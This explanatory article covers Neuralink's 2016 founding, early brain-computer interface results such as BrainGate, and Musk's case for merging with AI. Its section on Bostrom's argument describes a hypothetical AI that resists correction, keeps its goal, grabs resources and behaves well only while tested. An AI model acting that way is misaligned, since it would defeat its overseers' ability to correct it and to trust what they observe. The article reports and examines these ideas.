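# Neuralink's founding as a response to AI risk, and how the case for merging with AI was received

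## What could a brain-computer interface do in 2016, and what was the fear about AI?

Neuralink is an American company that develops brain implants. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2016 with engineers and neuroscientists. In 2017 he said that fast links between brains and computers would let people merge with artificial intelligence (AI), which would keep them from falling behind it or being harmed by it. Neuroscientists and AI safety researchers have disputed that claim. The company has worked mostly on medical devices. In November 2026 it won clearance to start a pivotal trial in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that provides the main evidence for an application to sell a device.

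Musk's claim connects brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) with the worry that AI might one day escape human control. A BCI is a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. In 2017 Musk and others also used the term "brain-machine interface".

### From neuron to cursor

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. The motor cortex, a strip of tissue near the top of the brain, sends the commands for movement. After a spinal injury, those commands no longer reach the muscles. Until the mid-2000s, researchers had only indirect evidence that the cortex still produced them years after the injury.

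Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues (2006), in *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia*, found that it did. Their volunteer was a 25-year-old man whose spinal cord had been severed by a knife in 2001. He was the first person in the trial of BrainGate, an implant system that a company called Cyberkinetics was then developing and a group of universities and hospitals later took on. In 2004 surgeons pressed a chip four millimetres square into his motor cortex. It had 100 needle electrodes, each a millimetre long, 96 of which could record. Wires ran from the chip to a titanium socket that sat on his skull and stuck out through the skin, and a cable connected the socket to computers beside his wheelchair.

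Engineers call each electrode's stream of signals a channel, but a channel does not always correspond to one neuron. Some electrodes were close enough to two neurons to record a distinct signal from each, while others picked up only noise. On an average day the 96 channels yielded about 27 distinguishable signals, which the researchers called units, and the count ranged from 3 to 57.

To turn that activity into movement on a screen, the system needs a decoder, the software that converts recorded brain signals into commands. Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues (2024), in *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*, use the BrainGate case to explain how researchers train one. A technician moved a cursor around a screen with a mouse, and the volunteer imagined that his own hand was steering it. The computer logged the firing of every unit alongside the cursor's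 path. One unit fired faster when he imagined moving up, another when he imagined moving down, a preference that neuroscientists call directional tuning. From the log the software worked out a set of weights, and the cursor's position then became a weighted sum:

horizontal position = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the recent firing rate of the first unit and w₁ is its weight. A unit that fires mostly for rightward movement gets a large positive weight, and one that fires equally for left and right gets a weight near zero. A second set of weights gives the vertical position. The team then replaced the technician's cursor with one controlled by these weighted sums.

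Hochberg and colleagues reported that over six sessions the man reached 73 to 95 percent of his targets, and that a successful move took him 2.5 seconds on average. People with working hands and an ordinary mouse needed about one second. The cursor wobbled, and he had trouble holding it still, but he could open a simulated email or operate a television while talking to someone.

The decoder recovers only the movement a person is trying to make, from activity in the area of cortex that would normally control it, so it does not read minds in the everyday sense.

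The weights also become less accurate over time because the chip shifts slightly, the tissue around it changes, and the neurons change their behavior. According to Muirhead and colleagues, a cell that fires strongly for leftward movement one week may show no such preference the next. Every session in the first BrainGate trial therefore began with new training. By 2015 researchers had software that inferred afterward which target the user had been aiming at and corrected the weights during ordinary use. The software did not stop the signals themselves from fading, a slower process that starts within months as the electrodes degrade and scar-like tissue grows around them.

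### Recording, stimulating and the skull in between

BrainGate's chip recorded neural activity. A BCI can also stimulate neurons by passing current through an electrode to make nearby cells fire. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay whose author interviewed half of Neuralink's founding team, quotes the neuroscientist Flip Sabes on why stimulation is harder than recording. Playing a recorded pattern back into the brain does not recreate the original activity, because many other neurons influence each one. The current also spreads, so an electrode aimed at a few cells makes a jumble of cells fire.

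Even so, the devices that had reached ordinary patients by 2016 were crude stimulators. A cochlear implant turns sound into pulses on the auditory nerve. Most had about 16 electrodes, which was enough for deaf people to hold conversations, though Wait But Why estimates that matching the richness of natural hearing would take about 3,500. The Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight, had 60 electrodes for a retina of about a million neurons, and it let blind users see vague edges and patches of light and dark. Deep brain stimulation, in use since the late 1980s, reduces the tremor of Parkinson's disease. One or two wires, usually with four contacts each, run deep into the brain, and a pacemaker-like unit in the chest sends pulses through them.

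Sources differ on whether all of these count as BCIs. Wait But Why includes them, but Ekanayake's *Neural interface technologies* treats BCIs and therapeutic stimulation as "related but distinct fields". The difference matters when people cite one as a precedent for the other. Cochlear implants send signals to a nerve, and deep brain stimulation adjusts a malfunctioning circuit. Neither extracts a stream of information from the cortex, which BrainGate did and a merger with AI would need to do on a far larger scale.

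Brain activity can be recorded without surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and people had controlled computers with it for years. But each electrode picks up a blurred average of millions of neurons through skin and bone, which limits how precise the signal can be and how fast it can carry information. Wait But Why likens it to hanging microphones on the outside wall of a baseball stadium, where they would pick up the roar after a home run but no conversations. Sheets of electrodes laid on the brain's surface, under the skull, are more precise, resolving activity to about a centimetre, but only needles in the cortex can pick out single cells.

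They pick out very few of them. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds about 40,000 neurons, and the whole cortex about 20 billion.

### How fast, and for how many people

The usual yardstick for a BCI is bandwidth, the amount of information the link carries per second. The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The best figures from around 2016 come from Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, who tested three BrainGate volunteers, two with ALS and one with a spinal injury. The volunteers steered a cursor to whichever square lit up in a six-by-six grid. The researchers scored them with a deliberately strict formula:

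bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. Each mistake cancels a correct choice, much as a typing error requires a press of the backspace key. With 36 squares, a correct selection is worth about 5.1 bits. The three volunteers averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, so the fastest made one net correct choice roughly every 1.4 seconds. On a finer grid he reached 4.2 bits per second. The previous best for an implant in a person with paralysis was 0.93, and the EEG systems in the researchers' survey of earlier work ranged from 0.01 to 0.60.

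Part of the gain came from better decoding. Two of the volunteers could click on a target instead of holding the cursor over it. To click, they attempted or imagined squeezing one hand, which a second algorithm learned to detect. In typing tests, the fastest volunteer copied 39 characters a minute, or 7.8 words. Pandarinath and colleagues compared this with 12 to 19 words a minute for able-bodied people on smartphones and 90 to 170 for speech. They were measuring peak performance, and they recalibrated the system before each set of tests.

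Very few people had such implants in 2016. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal) counts 16 recipients from the first in 1998 to the end of 2013, and 67 by the end of 2023, so the 2016 total lay between those figures. The count covers trials of devices for communication, movement or touch, and no regulator had approved any of those devices for sale when the paper was written. In 2016, one group stimulated the cortex to produce sensations of touch, and another used a volunteer's brain signals to drive the muscles of a paralysed limb.

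The surgery looked tolerable for people with a lot to gain from it. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers all 14 people who received the BrainGate implant between 2004 and 2021. They had 68 problems related to the device, about half of them irritation or other changes of the skin around the incision or the socket. Six of the problems were serious. Two volunteers had seizures within days of the operation. Nobody developed an infection inside the skull, and nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the implant. The sample was small, however, and everyone in it was already severely paralysed.

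In 2016, when Musk was assembling his company, the state of the art was eight words a minute, which implants have since surpassed. A 2026 paper, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, at an average of 56 words a minute. By November 2026, about 120 people in China had carried an implant for more than a month, according to the scientist Hong Bo in *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

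### Restoration and enhancement

Typing eight words a minute is more impressive for someone with ALS than for a healthy person. Pandarinath and colleagues cite a survey in which 59 percent of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with a BCI that managed two to three words a minute, and all three volunteers in their own study typed at least that fast. A healthy person could already type faster on a phone, without brain surgery.

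Restoration means giving back an ability that someone has lost, and enhancement means giving a healthy person a new or greater ability. Researchers sometimes used words that suggested enhancement. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography*, a 2015 review, says BCIs might "assist, augment, or repair" human functions, but it is about helping people with disabilities. Practically all the work with implants up to 2016 was restoration, partly because the risk of opening a skull is easier to justify ethically when the patient cannot move or speak, and partly because patients were the only market. Merging with AI would be enhancement, and for nearly everyone, so the BrainGate results give the idea only limited support. They showed that a computer could pick up intentions from a human cortex, but left open whether it could ever do so fast enough, or safely enough,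 for a healthy person to want it.

### The worry about superintelligence

Musk wanted such an interface because of a fear about AI that reached a wide public in 2014, when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the word to mean AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system existed, and he did not claim to know when one would. He compared people's position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than people but now depend on human decisions for their survival, because people are better at planning, making tools and organising themselves. A machine that surpassed people in the same way could end up deciding what happened to humanity. Bostrom thought this change might also come quickly. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system that did it better than its makers could help produce a still better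 successor, and AI might far surpass people within months or even days.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. A powerful machine with good aims would be welcome, but Bostrom argued that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, because a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, even a trivial one. In his best-known example, a system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unaltered, and acquiring money and materials would help a system achieve nearly any goal, but would also set it against anyone who tried to correct it. Testing might not reveal the problem, since a system able to recognise a test could behave well until nobody could stop it. Some people therefore feared a loss of control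 that they would have only one chance to prevent.

Bostrom classed this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war or a plague that killed millions would fall outside the definition if civilisation could recover. Many AI researchers were unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, likened working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars. The argument rested on reasoning about machines that nobody had built, with little experimental evidence for or against it. Bostrom's answer was that people would have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence existed, and nobody could say how long that would take.

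## How did worry about AI lead Musk to found Neuralink?

Musk was an early reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In August 2014, weeks after the book came out in Britain, he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A few months later, he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was "our biggest existential threat" (Digital Trends, 2016). He founded Neuralink almost two years after the first warning, and in the meantime he changed his mind about what to do.

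In 2015 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, asked Musk whether he would ever help to build superintelligent AI. Musk answered that people shouldn't build it at all. By 2017 he had changed his mind, telling Urban that his warnings had plainly had no effect, so he would have to help develop AI "in a way that's good". His first attempt was OpenAI, a non-profit research company that he founded in December 2015 with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, and others. OpenAI intended to publish its discoveries so that no single company could monopolise the technology.

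Musk was still worried in February 2016, when he told colleagues in a private email that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He had no audience to impress, as the email became public only through his later lawsuit against OpenAI. By the time he wrote it, or soon after, he was looking for someone to run a brain-implant company.

### Neural lace

The evidence for that early start comes from Max Hodak, a biomedical engineer who became Neuralink's first president. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2026), a podcast interview, Hodak recalled an email that Altman sent one night in early 2016 with the subject line "crazy question". Altman wrote that Musk was starting a BCI company and asked who should run it. Hodak thought of some friends at MIT, then wrote back an hour later to suggest himself. Musk already had the idea and the name.

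Musk was more guarded in public. On 1 June 2016 he talked about "neural lace" at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives in southern California. The phrase comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture science fiction novels, where it means an interface to the whole brain. Musk worried that AI would leave people so far behind that they became its pets. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying "I don't love the idea of being a house cat" and suggesting an extra layer of AI for the brain as perhaps the best solution. Business Insider reported that he thought companies needed to work on it. "Somebody's gotta do it, I'm not saying I will," he said, according to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*. He added that he probably should if nobody else did.

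Musk incorporated Neuralink on 21 June, less than three weeks after he raised the idea on stage. If Hodak's memory is right, Musk had decided months earlier and was testing the idea on an audience, though the dates alone might suggest that he talked himself into it on stage. Hodak was recalling events from ten years before, but he remembered the subject line and the hour's delay, and people tend to retain such details about an email that changed their career.

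The best contemporary evidence of Musk's motive is *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), an interview that Altman published on 15 September. In it, Altman refers to OpenAI as six months old, so the two men probably recorded it around June, close to the date of Neuralink's incorporation. Musk said AI was the thing most likely to affect humanity in the near term. He then described how people could "merge with AI" by improving the "neural link" between the cortex and their phones and computers. He said this would "solve the control problem as well" if anyone who wanted it could have it. Neither man mentioned a company for this work, although according to Hodak, Altman had been helping to staff Neuralink.

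So Musk was already connecting brain implants with AI risk when he set up Neuralink, months before the public knew about the company. The risk he described to Altman differed somewhat from Bostrom's. He said he was less concerned about AI developing a will of its own "right off the bat" than about a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency getting hold of it. The following spring, he mentioned to Urban both the danger of a small group monopolising AI and the danger of the AI itself going rogue.

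Hodak said Neuralink grew out of a shifting group of people who met about one evening a week through the second half of 2016. They had no particular device in mind. Musk wanted to gather the smartest people he could find and give them the money to do whatever made sense, and they eventually agreed on thin, flexible polymer threads carrying electrodes. Hodak called AI "the genuine motivating factor." The lack of a technical plan fits that description, since a founder motivated by a particular device would have started with it. It also fits how Urban, who had written about Tesla and SpaceX, thought Musk worked: he always chose a change he wanted in the world first, then looked for a business that could bring it about.

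### "Just too slow"

Brain implants were not the obvious way to improve human abilities. Musk told Altman that as a student he had picked genetics as one of the five fields he thought would matter most to the future. In the same interview, he ranked genetics second in importance after AI because it might cure inherited diseases and prevent dementia, and he mentioned a faster interface with the brain only after that.

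When Urban asked why he had chosen implants over genetics, Musk said that genetics was "just too slow". People take twenty years to become adults, he said, and "we just don't have that amount of time". He seems to have been thinking of changes made before birth. Even if parents in 2017 could have chosen genes for higher intelligence, their child would not have grown up until the late 2030s, whereas an implant could go into someone who was already an adult. Musk guessed in 2017 that implants were eight to ten years away from being usable by people without disabilities, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients.

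The remark makes sense only if there was a deadline. Musk told Urban that he did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of an interface that could merge people with it. Someone who wanted only to treat disease or make people cleverer could wait a generation. Of Musk's statements about Neuralink, this is the strongest evidence that AI affected a practical decision, although he gave the explanation after he had made the choice.

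### How the news broke

Musk may have had the name in mind from the start, but "NeuraLink" belonged to Pedram Mohseni and Randolph Nudo, two researchers who had planned a brain-implant company of their own. In January 2017, people acting for Musk approached them and bought the rights to the name.

The same month, he sat on a panel with Bostrom at an AI safety conference in Asilomar, California. He described the brain as having two layers: the limbic system, which deals with emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does the thinking. He said a "digital tertiary layer" would sit on top of these. He thought phones and computers already supplied this layer, but that the connection to it was too slow.

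In February Musk took the idea to the World Government Summit in Dubai, an annual meeting of officials and business leaders. He told them that a fast interface with the brain might help with two problems, which he called control and usefulness. By usefulness he meant what people would be good for once machines did most things better. This worry is different from extinction, because people with nothing useful to do might still be safe, as a well-kept house cat is. Musk told Urban that "a house cat's a good outcome, by the way". His case for implants was therefore partly about status and purpose, though he usually presented it as a matter of survival.

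Musk had not yet publicly connected any of these remarks with a company when The Wall Street Journal reported, on 27 March 2017, that he had launched Neuralink to link brains with computers. According to the newspaper, the company had registered in California the previous July as a medical research business, and its first products might be implants for disorders such as epilepsy or severe depression. Hodak told the paper that the company was still "embryonic".

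Musk replied on Twitter the next day, promising a long article on Wait But Why and writing that it was hard to find the time for Neuralink, "but existential risk is too high not to". The tweet did not mention AI, but after three years of his warnings, most of his followers probably knew that was the risk he meant. This was the first time he had publicly given existential risk as his own reason for working on the company, rather than as a reason for somebody to build such a thing.

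Urban's essay came out on 20 April. Musk had spoken with him several times and given him access to the whole founding team. At about 38,000 words, the essay remains the fullest account of what Musk thought he was doing, though it is a sympathetic one. Urban admitted that he was somewhere between believing what Musk said about merging with AI and "taking his word for it". After describing the danger from AI and Musk's answer to it, he wrote, "And that's why Elon started Neuralink", based on what Musk had told him.

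Other journalists simplified the story. Four days later, Shen (2017) wrote a piece for the business magazine Fortune titled *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*. The headline is catchy but misleading, because Musk had talked about dictators, monopolies and humans becoming pets at least as much as about hostile machines. It also omits that Neuralink hoped to start by selling a device for people with serious brain injuries, which Musk expected to bring to market in about four years.

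### The eight co-founders

Musk told Urban that he had met more than a thousand people while assembling the team. The work involved surgery, electronics, materials and neuroscience, so he looked for people who had already combined several fields. He also wanted them to care more about industrial results than publishing papers, and to fully support the larger mission. Eight members of the team count as co-founders.

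| Co-founder | Field | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Max Hodak | Biomedical engineering and software | Worked in a leading BCI laboratory at Duke University, then founded Transcriptic, whose robots ran experiments for scientists over the internet |
| Philip "Flip" Sabes | Neuroscience | Ran a BCI laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco |
| Tim Gardner | Neuroscience | Put implants in birds at Boston University to study how the brain assembles a song |
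| Tim Hanson | Surgical robotics | Came through the same Duke laboratory as Hodak and had the original idea of sewing electrodes into the brain |
| Vanessa Tolosa | Microfabrication | Designed materials that the body tolerates |
| Paul Merolla | Chip design | Spent seven years at IBM as lead designer on a project to build chips modelled on the brain |
| Dongjin "DJ" Seo | Electrical engineering | Designed "neural dust", hair-width sensors that communicate by ultrasound, at the University of California, Berkeley |
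| Benjamin Rapoport | Neurosurgery | Led Neuralink's surgical team at first |

Several of the eight already knew one another. Hodak described a very small community in which he, Hanson and some of Hanson's later colleagues had overlapped for years. None of the eight had made a career in AI safety. They had chosen to work on brain interfaces, or the technology that goes into them, before Musk argued that AI made the work urgent. Sabes and Gardner gave up tenured posts to join, which shows that they believed in the company, but not which of its aims they believed in.

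Neuralink's team may not have shared Musk's fear of AI. Urban spent weeks trying to get them to talk about life in 2052, and likened it to pulling teeth. One reluctant member eventually conceded that they were dreamers, and that science fiction had drawn many of them into the field. Urban also spoke to neuroscientists outside the company. He wrote that people worked on brain interfaces for many reasons, but that he rarely met anyone besides Musk who was motivated by urgency. The team's reluctance is weak evidence by itself, since engineers are often shy of forecasts and Musk had hired these ones for their interest in concrete results.

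"Each of the cofounders wanted something different," Hanson later told Kahn and Vanian (2022) for *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup*, in Fortune. Hanson and one other co-founder leaned towards basic science, and others wanted to treat disease. Hodak also cared about treatment, but hoped for a device with broad appeal. Musk saw medicine as one part of the work, but his goal was to empower healthy people. Former employees also told Kahn and Vanian that these aims had been in tension from the beginning. Hanson had left in 2018, so he may have remembered the disagreements more vividly than the common purpose. But the ambitions he described were ordinary scientific ones, and he had no obvious reason to invent them.

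Seo, who stayed and became president, was asked in 2024 how his interest in the brain began, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. Grandparents on both sides of his family had severe Alzheimer's disease, and he watched it take away their identities. He moved to the United States as a teenager speaking no English and felt cut off from the people around him, so he taught himself the language, partly from science fiction such as *Neuromancer* and *Snow Crash*. At university he liked making very small things that did something clever. He did not mention fear of AI among his reasons.

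There is less evidence about Sabes and Rapoport. Sabes told Urban that brain chips seemed far less strange to neuroscientists than to the public, because patients with Parkinson's disease or deafness already had them. He treated Neuralink as a continuation of medical work. Rapoport left in 2018, in large part over safety, and started a company that lays electrodes on the surface of the brain without piercing it. A surgeon who thought that AI left humanity only a few years might have accepted more risk to patients, though Rapoport could also have doubted that a riskier device would help Neuralink reach its goal any sooner.

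Hodak comes closest to Musk. He told Y Combinator that greater intelligence had a history of being dangerous, since humans dominate the planet and keep their nearest relatives behind glass so that they don't die out. Bostrom had made much the same point using gorillas as an example. Yet Hodak had wanted to work on BCIs since college and had been doing experiments with primates since 2008, long before *Superintelligence* was published. In the interview transcript *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he said that whether people would one day merge with AI depended on what one meant. He was more interested in how billions of neurons produce a single experience and whether engineers could extend that experience into a machine, as if adding a third hemisphere to the brain. Most of his other answers were about restoring sight and living longer. He accepts the danger from AI, but he would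 probably have been building brain interfaces without it.

### Kernel and Facebook

Two other technology companies took up brain interfaces at about the same time. One was Kernel, which Bryan Johnson founded in 2016 and put $100 million of his own money into, having sold the payments company Braintree for $800 million. He first planned an implant to restore failing memory, and he hoped eventually to improve the minds of healthy people. Johnson wrote about AI too, but as a partner that human intelligence should develop alongside, and he saw combining the two mainly as an opportunity. Kernel soon moved away from implants. By 2021, when Lex Fridman tried on its helmet for the *Bryan Johnson* episode of his podcast, the company was shining lasers through the skull and measuring the light that scattered back. The helmet had 52 modules, each with one laser and six sensors.

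Facebook announced its project on 19 April 2017, the day before Urban's essay appeared. Regina Dugan, who ran the company's hardware research group, said it wanted people to type 100 words a minute straight from the brain, without surgery. The fastest BrainGate volunteer had recently managed eight with an implant. Dugan's reason was convenience, since people could send a message without taking out a phone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had similarly told Urban in a discussion of virtual reality that users might eventually prefer thinking a command to pressing a button on a controller. Facebook gave up on the headset in 2021.

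Musk, Johnson and Zuckerberg all wanted faster communication between brains and computers, and all three imagined selling it to healthy people, but only Musk felt there was an emergency. Wanting such a device therefore doesn't show that someone fears AI. Since Kernel and Facebook were also interested, some wealthy technology company would probably have tried to build one around 2017 even if Bostrom had never written his book.

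### Whose reason was it?

Nearly all the evidence that worry about AI led to Neuralink's founding comes from Musk. He made the remarks at the Code Conference, in Dubai and on Twitter, and he was the source for Urban's conclusion. Hodak is the only co-founder who has confirmed the motive in any detail, and he knows of it from working with Musk and hearing him explain it. No known founding document gives addressing AI risk as the company's purpose. The goal that Urban first heard, "to accelerate the advent of a whole-brain interface", did not include a reason for wanting one, and the company's California registration was for medical research.

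Musk also had reasons to talk up the danger. Saving humanity is a better recruiting pitch than another medical device, and it brought Neuralink more attention than a small company without a product would normally get. But he had been giving these warnings since 2014, when he had no implants to sell, and his private email about DeepMind matches his public tone. He also supplied $100 million of the $158 million Neuralink had raised by 2019. That spending shows he wanted the company to exist, but it doesn't establish his motive, since Johnson spent the same amount on Kernel for different reasons.

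He was less generous with his time. Former employees told Kahn and Vanian that he came to the office about once a week at first and later about twice a quarter, often for only a few hours. They said that when he pressed them to go faster, he sometimes spoke of patients, saying, "Guys, we need to do this, people need this device." One former employee thought that emails from desperate patients had often prompted him. He may have sincerely wanted to help patients as well as to reduce the risk from AI.

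There is good evidence that Musk founded Neuralink because he was worried about AI. His statements about this are consistent and predate the company, and his choice of implants over genetics is hard to explain otherwise. But most of the people who built the device and have explained why they joined came for the science, the engineering or the patients. They could have done the same work without believing that it would protect anyone from AI.

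## How was merging with AI supposed to keep people safe?

Urban set out Musk's argument in the last part of his essay for Wait But Why, mixing long quotations from Musk with his own explanations. Urban described the terms of his access in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, an interview about the essay. He took no money from Musk, and he let Neuralink read the draft only to catch errors and trade secrets. He also said that he probably wouldn't have written about the company if he had wanted to be really critical. The essay is therefore likely to be a faithful account of what Musk thought, but Urban was not trying to find holes in it. Musk filled in other steps in interviews between 2016 and 2019. Put together, the argument has seven premises:

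1. AI far more capable than people is coming, and nobody can stop it.
2. The danger is that a few people will monopolise it, or that it will pursue aims of its own.
3. The more separate AI is from people, the likelier it is to turn on them.
4. How separate it is depends on bandwidth, and above all on how fast people can get information out of their heads.
5. Brain implants can raise that bandwidth by orders of magnitude.
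6. People would experience a closely linked AI as part of themselves, and billions of linked people would keep power spread out.
7. All this can happen before superintelligence gets too far ahead.

If all seven are true, building fast brain implants is urgent, even for people who have nothing wrong with them.

### Superman and the house cat

Musk expected AI to overtake people because it kept winning at games with more and more possible moves. Google's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and Musk told Urban that about a year later it was beating the fifty best players every time. Go allows far more possibilities than chess, and a video game such as Dota 2 allows more still. Musk thought machines would keep moving up this scale, and he placed reality at the top of it.

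Urban gave an economic reason why nobody could stop this. People build whatever creates value, a thinking machine would create a lot of it, and no single person or government can call off the whole effort. Musk put more of the blame on slow regulators. In September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan, according to a Singju Post transcript, that he had spent years trying to get people to slow AI down or regulate it, and that this had been "futile". He said governments usually act after a technology has killed people, and then take years about it. Car makers had fought off seat belts for more than a decade, and a delay like that would be too long for AI. This first premise matters because anyone who thinks a law or a treaty could hold AI back has less reason to want an implant.

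The second premise covers two dangers. One is that a single malicious person could hold power that nobody else has. Musk said it would be fine if everyone came from Superman's home planet, but not if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality. The other, which Bostrom raised, is an AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Musk told Rogan that people using AI as a weapon against each other would most likely be the earlier problem.

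His house-cat comparison describes a milder outcome than either. Musk told Urban that people would have to choose between merging with AI and being left behind, "effectively useless or like a pet". A house cat is warm and well fed, but only because its owner likes having it around. It decides very little about its own life and cannot make its owner keep it. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports on a November 2018 television interview in which he used a grimmer comparison, much like Bostrom's gorillas. He said that humans had outsmarted the other primates and pushed them into small habitats and zoos.

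### Why a closer AI would be a safer one

Most people who argue that AI is risky would accept something like the first two premises. Musk added the third, telling Urban that the more AI is "other", "the more likely it is to turn on us". He asked how anyone could make sure that AIs' goals didn't run against humanity's if the AIs were all separate from people and vastly more intelligent.

Musk modeled the alternative on the simplified brain he had described at Asilomar, with the cortex on top of the limbic system. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, a 2019 interview, he said the dumb part, the limbic system, controls the smart part, though one would expect the reverse. In his account, the cortex devotes an enormous amount of thought to satisfying the limbic system, which doesn't understand how the cortex does this and doesn't need to. He often added that he had never met anyone who wanted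 to get rid of either part.

If that picture is right, every human brain already contains a lesser intelligence living safely with a greater one. Gorillas and house cats, by contrast, have separate bodies and interests from humans. Musk hoped that AI could work on the cortex's behalf despite being much cleverer, as the cortex does for the limbic system.

The comparison also explains why he cared so much about speed. At Asilomar, according to Big Think, he contrasted the weak link between people and their devices with the "good bandwidth" between the cortex and the limbic system. He thought output was the weakest part, because people can take in a picture at a glance but have to talk or type to reply, and that phones had made this worse because people type on them with two thumbs instead of ten fingers.

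Speed was part of the problem, but Musk also described language as a lossy form of compression, meaning that some of the information is lost. A speaker compresses an idea into words, and a listener tries to reconstruct it while guessing at what the speaker had in mind. Musk told Urban that he could picture a bouquet of flowers clearly but would need a lot of words to convey even an approximation of it. He thought a direct link would let two people exchange the concept itself.

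Musk argued that people's slow output was dangerous. If people are too slow to talk to, he said, the AI "is just going to go by itself". He didn't explain why, but his reasoning seems to be that an AI working thousands of times faster than its user can give instructions has to make most of its decisions without any. On this view, the faster the AI gets, the less of its behavior reflects what the user wanted, and a faster link would let the user shape more of it. This is premise 4, and it makes bandwidth the problem to fix. Many have doubted a separate claim, that slow communication is what holds people back.

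### The digital tertiary layer

Musk used "digital tertiary layer" loosely, sometimes for the phones and computers people already own, sometimes for the implant, and sometimes for the AI it would connect to. Urban tried to clarify the term by separating hardware from activity. In his account, the electrodes would be a new physical part of the brain, as the cortex is. People experience the thoughts that pass through their cortex rather than the tissue itself, and they would likewise experience the AI's activity rather than the electrodes.

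Musk insisted that people with phones were already cyborgs. He told Urban that one person with a laptop could outdo an Empire State Building full of people with calculators. Leaving a phone at home felt to many people like missing a limb. Urban said that people are cyborgs because of what they can do, and that it hardly matters whether the equipment is inside or outside the skull.

The claim that people already have a third layer helps the case for merging. If it is true, a merger has begun and only the connection is poor. An implant would then improve something familiar, and nobody would have to decide whether to become a different kind of creature. The claim also shifts attention from whether to merge to how quickly the link can improve, which is an engineering question.

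Musk's answer to that question is premise 5. He told Urban that a direct neural interface should improve on typing by "many orders of magnitude". Three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000, would raise 15 words a minute on a phone to 15,000. He never said how large an improvement a merger would require.

Urban told Next Big Idea Club that existing devices could handle at most a few hundred neurons at a time, and that reaching a million would let people do "an amazing amount of stuff". Neuralink hoped to start something like Moore's law, the decades-long doubling trend in the number of transistors on a chip. The final goal was a whole-brain interface that could communicate with practically every neuron. Neuroscientists disagreed about whether any of this was feasible, let alone soon.

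### "It's you"

Premise 6 is that the AI would feel like part of the person, which a fast link alone wouldn't guarantee. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," Musk told Urban. People who need food say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", and Musk expected them to identify with the AI in the same way. Someone whose AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

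Urban found this idea hard to keep clear in his mind. At first he kept imagining the AI as an external voice. One night, while rereading Musk's remarks, he understood how the AI could be fully himself. The next day he tried to explain it to a friend, and both ended up confused. He thought it was difficult because he had to imagine two unfamiliar things at once, the interface and the superhuman AI.

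Musk's description leaves a small gap in the argument, because an AI could feel like part of a person without sharing that person's goals. Musk treated the two as going together, as they more or less do with the cortex and the limbic system. AI safety researchers later questioned that assumption.

The other half of premise 6 is that a very large number of people would merge with AI. Musk imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". All of them would be powerful, so they would keep one another in check. Urban compared this to a billion Supermen. At Asilomar, Musk said that AI would then be tied to "the sum of individual human will" and that society would probably be more egalitarian than it already was. This is why he wanted a robot to do the surgery. He told Fridman that implants could never reach large numbers of people if they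 depended on neurosurgeons, and that he wanted a large number of people to determine the future.

### OpenAI's half of the plan

Neuralink alone could not spread power widely. If only a few people had fast links to the best AI, they would be the monopolists described in premise 2, and better equipped than before. Musk's other company was supposed to prevent that.

Urban used Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of the people, by the people and for the people to explain how OpenAI and Neuralink would divide the work. OpenAI would ensure that AI was made by the people and for the people, because its researchers would publish their discoveries for anyone to use. Neuralink would make AI *of* the people, as a part of them. Six months before Musk incorporated Neuralink, the founding announcement by OpenAI (2015), which named Musk and Altman as co-chairs, had said that AI should be "an extension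 of individual human wills". Musk's later plan for the brain reads like a literal version of that phrase, although the phrase does not require an implant, since a spreadsheet also extends its user's will in some sense.

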